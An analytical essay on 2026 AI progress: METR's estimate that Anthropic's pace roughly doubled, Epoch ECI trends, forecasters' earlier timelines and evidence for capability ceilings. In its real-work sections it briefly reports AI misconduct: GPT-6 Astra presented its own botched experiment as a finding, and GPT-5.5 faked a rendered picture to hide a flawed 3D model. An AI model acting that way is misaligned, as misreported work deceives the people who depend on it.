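| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 (no new record) | 15.6 | 19.1 | 1.5 |

Anthropic seems to have sped up on this measure too, so its choice of internal benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. But more than half of the extra speed in the middle row comes from Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Fable 5's score is also uncertain, and the ends of its 90% interval would give ratios of 1.4 and 2.1.

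The choice of breakpoint matters less here. If the series ends with Fable 5, moving the breakpoint to other record-setting Claude models between August 2025 and February 2026 gives ratios from 1.5 to 1.7.

These data show no sign that progress is accelerating again across the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's linear trend for reasoning models predicts a score of about 162 on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. By the end of July, the trend line had reached 164 and no model had beaten Fable 5, so the frontier was slightly behind the old trend. During this time, by METR's estimate, Anthropic was progressing much faster than before.

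Extending the line gives about 167 for mid-October and 168 for mid-November. If the pace had doubled in June, the frontier would have reached about 174 by mid-November. Recent scores are typically uncertain by about three points either way, so a six-point difference should be just large enough to see.

Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, top its revised index. We would expect this even without an acceleration, because steady progress would also have added about six points since June. To detect an acceleration, we need to know how far the new models are above a trend fitted to revised scores, which rankings don't show. Fitting that trend requires rescoring the older models, because Epoch switched to a Bayesian method in November, and the switch alone could make a new score look too high or too low against the old trend line.

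### Was it a jump, or a faster rate?

Unreleased models explain part of the gap between METR's estimate and the public trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate hasn't otherwise changed. That argument is much harder to make when the newer internal models are included.

By a rough calculation, if Anthropic's frontier rose 29 points a year instead of 15, it would be about 14 points above its old trend after a year. The jump to Mythos Preview accounts for about six of those points, so something else must explain the other eight, although Anthropic may have rescaled the index between the two estimates.

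dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits well. If the change in slope comes ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it, the ratio is 1.69. The data are therefore consistent with a jump plus a speed-up that is real but smaller than twofold. dprkay thinks the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

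The size of the jump is hard to reconcile with METR's statement about compute. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out later, and the obvious reason would be that it used more training compute. dprkay suggests METR may have meant only that compute didn't start doubling faster, in which case a single large model could still have used more. Mythos Preview may also have followed the long-term trend in compute while Opus 4.7 fell below it. The relevant numbers aren't public.

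### Was Anthropic catching up?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simpler account of both accelerations in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this view, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The industry's frontier began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models were the most capable at the time. The frontier is not now rising four times as fast as the original trend, as it would be if its rate had doubled twice.

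The public scores support much of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's pace increased much more over the later period. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, but in June 2026 its Fable 5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

Catching up would also explain why Mythos Preview was on trend on a version of the ECI but had made about six months of progress in 2.2 months on the AECI, a difference Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He suggested that Anthropic's larger set of benchmarks might be responsible. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the ECI chart had only converted the scores so that readers could compare them with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. If Anthropic started from behind,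 the same score can be far above its own trend and on the industry's trend.

This weakens the case that AI caused the acceleration in late 2025, as METR partly concedes, but it doesn't settle what has happened since. If Anthropic had only been copying methods that others already knew, its progress should have slowed once it reached the frontier, and METR's data on unreleased models show no slowdown. nostalgebraist's version is harder to rule out because it predicts permanently faster progress rather than a temporary speedup.

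Data from the next year should help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic's rate of progress should keep increasing, and OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on AI, should speed up a second time. If the cause was the late arrival of a training method, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new rate.

A similar question applies to AI companies' combined revenue, whose growth has been approaching Anthropic's tenfold annual rate. Todd argued that the test would be whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it earned most of that revenue.

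### Can AI do AI research?

If AI is driving the acceleration, it should be getting better at research. According to METR, AI has so far sped up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant to people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' research abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

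AI models' results on everyday work are less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that the tasks models can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

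Naam's data give good reason to doubt that a doubling on the AECI means a doubling in useful research. They are weaker evidence against acceleration, because he compares growth with forecasts rather than with growth in earlier years. A horizon can fall short of a very steep forecast and still be growing faster than before. His analysis also uses little data from Anthropic, the one company where METR looked for a speed-up and found one.

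### How forecasters used the result

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's report as the biggest single reason. The update focuses on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI.

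They first estimate that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. METR's figures give about the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because employees' work is only one input to progress.

The group then used several methods to project when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

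| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

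All the authors now expect this point to come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The first row is important because it doesn't assume that AI will keep speeding up its own development. If the rate of progress really has doubled, continuing at the new rate is enough to bring the date much closer. But the four methods aren't fully independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's slope has been overestimated, several of the projections will be too early.

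The February 2027 projection is the most fragile. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The projection uses only the runs that reach 1.7, so it rests on an extreme part of the model's forecast. When the group kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the projected date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs than in most that reached 1.7. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

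A forecaster who gets an unexpected result should doubt both the model and the measurement. If 80% of the speed-up is due to AI, the low end of METR's range, 1.3, would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the high end, the same calculation gives 2.6. METR's report therefore justifies a large shift towards earlier dates, but a forecast that treats 1.7 as certain ignores most of the uncertainty in the estimate behind it.

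## Would a capability ceiling show in these measures, and has one appeared?

A real ceiling on AI ability would show in these measures only after a delay, and only on tests with room left for higher scores. None had appeared in the broad public measures by late 2026. Some abilities that had looked stuck improved very quickly during the year. Others, such as vision, still lag, and models remain less reliable than their best results suggest.

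### Why a chart can go flat

A chart of AI progress can go flat because the test is saturated, because its tasks are too easy to measure the best models, or because the models have stopped improving.

Saturation is usually easy to recognise because the best scores are close to 100%. But faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score, making saturation look like a limit on the models. METR (2026) gives the example of the 99% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

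METR's actual task suite has a different problem, which is that it contains too few tasks that the best models often fail. A time horizon has no maximum score, but METR needs such tasks to measure it properly, and the suite still had few of them after METR enlarged it in January 2026. Suppose a suite's hardest tasks are ten jobs that each take a person 16 hours. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, a model that completes six of them has a 50% horizon of 24 hours. Seven successes give 37 hours and eight give 64, so a single lucky run could look like more than two months of progress. Ten successes give no upper limit.

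The real estimates are about this uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Details of the analysis also matter more than they used to. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

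METR has warned since May 2026 that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. If it had recorded every longer horizon as 16 hours, its chart would have gone flat even if ability kept doubling every few months. Missing models can also make the chart misleading. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, and says readers shouldn't treat the chart as a complete record because METR's capacity is limited.

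The same thing happened to the *Think Fast* suite, which measures how well models do without writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra came close to saturating the suite, so its time horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end exceeds the 7 minutes that models were originally forecast to pass by 2028.

A pause in real progress, like the lull after GPT-4, can also look like a ceiling.

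### How late a ceiling would show

Growth towards a limit often follows a logistic curve. This is the same S-shape that relates a test score to ability, but here it describes how ability itself changes over time. If y is the current level and L is the limit, then:

proportional growth rate = r(1 − y/L)

Here r is the growth rate far below the limit. At 10% of the limit, growth is still at 90% of that rate.

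Suppose time horizons start at one hour and double about every four months, but can never pass 100 hours. The table compares them with horizons that have no limit:

| Month | Horizon with a 100-hour limit | Horizon with no limit | Growth rate as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 99% |
| 14 | 10 hours | 11 hours | 90% |
| 20 | 25 hours | 33 hours | 75% |
| 27 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
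| 39 | 90 hours | 900 hours | 10% |

After 14 months the two horizons differ by only about an hour, which is too little to detect with error bars like those for Opus 4.6. A slowdown is no easier to detect in the growth rate, because 10% slower growth would lengthen METR's original doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 183, well within the margin of error.

Fitting a logistic curve to the early data doesn't reliably show where a ceiling is. METR points out that the early part of the curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the limit. METR also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing so far, but this doesn't rule out a limit at ten times today's level.

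A ceiling would look different on the ECI, where the frontier has risen in a straight line, at about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models. The frontier would have to be about six points below that line for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. That would take about five months if progress stopped completely, and about ten if the pace halved.

A slowdown on several unsaturated tests at once would be convincing evidence of a ceiling if developers were still putting more computing power and research effort into new models. If spending had stopped growing, progress might have slowed for lack of money, even if AI was not near any limit. Continuing to scale up computing power beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. That cost could therefore slow progress. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if ordinary people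 could do the tasks, because we would then know that higher scores are possible.

The ECI had shown no such slowdown by October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 166. The trend line for reasoning models had reached about 167 by then.

### The GPT-5 plateau

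Several commentators saw a plateau when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, and the computer scientist Cal Newport. Their main evidence was that GPT-5 seemed to many users only modestly better than OpenAI's previous models, though it came more than two years after GPT-4.

The ECI doesn't support this as a claim about overall ability, because its frontier rose as fast after GPT-5 as before. Much of the disappointment may come from the frequent releases that Ho and colleagues mention, which made each step look small.

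The narrower claim that pure scaling has limits holds up better. Pure scaling means making models bigger and training them on more data. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, Marcus says his well-known essay about deep learning "hitting a wall" was about those limits. He thinks many recent gains came from adding tools such as code interpreters and ways to check results. OpenAI's figures on text prediction also suggest that its gains came from sources other than pure scaling. One method can therefore have diminishing returns while AI systems keep improving through others, and overall scores can't show which methods are responsible.

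### The predicted end of fast gains from reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, from doubling about every three and a half months to the earlier pace of every seven months. The reason was that developers had begun with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power, but only for a limited time. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a fixed training budget, two tenfold increases would use the entire budget.

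One reader thought the slowdown had already begun, because progress on METR's chart of 80% horizons seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated some recent 50% estimates.

Later measurements don't show the slowdown. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.6 hours in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the frontier to about 8 hours by April 2026, but METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. That figure is at the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and the post predicted the full slowdown only by 2027, so the prediction could still come true. However, we may no longer be able to check it with METR's suite, which can't reliably measure models better than Mythos Preview.

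According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns inside Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if the prediction is right, progress would slow without reaching a ceiling, because horizons would still double every seven months.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Several of the forecasts for the end of 2026 came true many months early:

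| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

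Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also read benchmark scores too literally. Near the bottom of a benchmark's S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

These results rule out a ceiling below the levels forecasters expected for 2026, but not one above them. The first three rows also cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output or employment so far. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high.

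### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the best models scored under 1%. The low scores could easily have looked like a basic limit of language models.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

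The weakness was therefore short-lived. Astra's two scores also show that a model's apparent limit can come partly from its setup, since changing the setup closed the remaining 30-point gap. We can't tell how general the improvement is, because developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles once the test became well known. But ARC-AGI-3 is no longer evidence that models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind.

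### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for weaknesses on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One is a question about how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single try and 100% when allowed four attempts. But the same five averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

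Some drop is inevitable when every answer has to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The gap between 100% and 86% means that the leading models can do these tasks, but not consistently. For a company that wants to leave AI unsupervised, this unreliability can matter more than whether the model can solve harder problems.

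Kelly (2026) reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models made significant progress on the test in six months, so it doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving. Each original question had to produce at least one wrong answer from a panel of five models available in mid-2026, with four tries per model. Later models would therefore be likely to do better on the test, though the panel included a small, cheap model, so some questions may have been easy for the best models from the start.

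Marcus objects that the 50% success rate in METR's time horizons is a low bar, and that there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. So the gap between 50% and full reliability reflects both inconsistency and a lack of ability on particular tasks.

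### Vision and learning from experience

Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. This suggests that models often fail to get the right information from a picture, and that longer reasoning does little to make up for it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that depend on seeing what is in an image, also shows consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

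The 73% is a share of the errors, though, so it doesn't show whether vision is improving. Suppose a model makes 50 visual errors and 50 others, and its successor makes 25 and 9. Vision's share of the errors rises from 50% to about 74%, even though the number of visual errors halves. Nobody yet knows how long vision will lag, and to show that it had hit a ceiling, researchers would need scores on the same images from several generations of models.

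Learning from experience may be a more important weakness, because people get better at a job as they do it. Epoch AI tests this ability with EBR-bench, which is based on the card game Earthborne Rangers. But rising game scores can be hard to interpret, because a new model can start out better at planning or know more about the game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, but those models may have learned little while playing.

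*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) separates these possibilities by following models over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. It compares eleven models and varies how a model keeps its experience. In the baseline, the model forgets each attempt before the next one. Comparing this baseline with the same model given a memory shows how much the model gains from experience. If that gain stayed the same over several model generations while first attempts kept improving, that would be good evidence of a limit on learning in particular.

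### Real work

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own staff's work are the hardest to reconcile with the benchmark results. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

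A partly correct result can still be useless. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to notice the mistake and redo the experiment.

No model met the employee standard in November either (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But a pass mark this strict can hide progress, because a model that meets 65% of the requirements one year and 95% the next may fail every task both times.

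The choice of tasks can hide progress too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will fail every remaining task no matter how fast it improves.

Other tests of real work do show improvement. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, at least as well as a professional. Its top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and their rate on tasks lasting four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly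 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Reliability is much worse. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's success rate of 46% on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours, about eight times its 80% horizon. On METR's tidier tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, only four times its 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore seems to shorten the horizon more on real work than on METR's tasks, although the comparison involves different models and different ways of judging success. The low scores suggest a large lag, but they are still rising and show no sign yet of a ceiling.

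### Whether one weakness can hold back the rest

A single weak ability can hold back useful work even when everything else improves, because many jobs fail if any one step fails. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time but the tenth, which involves reading a diagram, only 60% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it completes the whole job only 55% of the time.

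| Change to the model | Average success per step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% |
| The nine strong steps improve to 99.9% | 96% | 59% |
| The weak step improves to 95% | 99% | 87% |

Cutting the model's mistakes on the nine strong steps to a tenth hardly helps, while fixing the weak step makes the model far more useful. Neither outcome is easy to predict from a broad indicator, because the average is high throughout.

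A person could get around the weak step by reading the diagram and leaving the rest to the model, or a program could supply the same information as text. In this example, a person who always read the diagram correctly would raise the success rate to 91%. A narrow weakness is therefore more of an obstacle to full automation than to saving people time.

The workaround fails when the weak ability is also needed to check the work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high. The Decoder explains that judging a design requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, which is what current agents do worst. For example, GPT-5.5 faked one architectural picture with an image generator while its 3D model was flawed, and a judge would have to open the model to notice.

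Weaknesses outside vision can have similar effects. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve very hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and he says most users' reactions have been negative. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as nearly as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe and probably harder to test.
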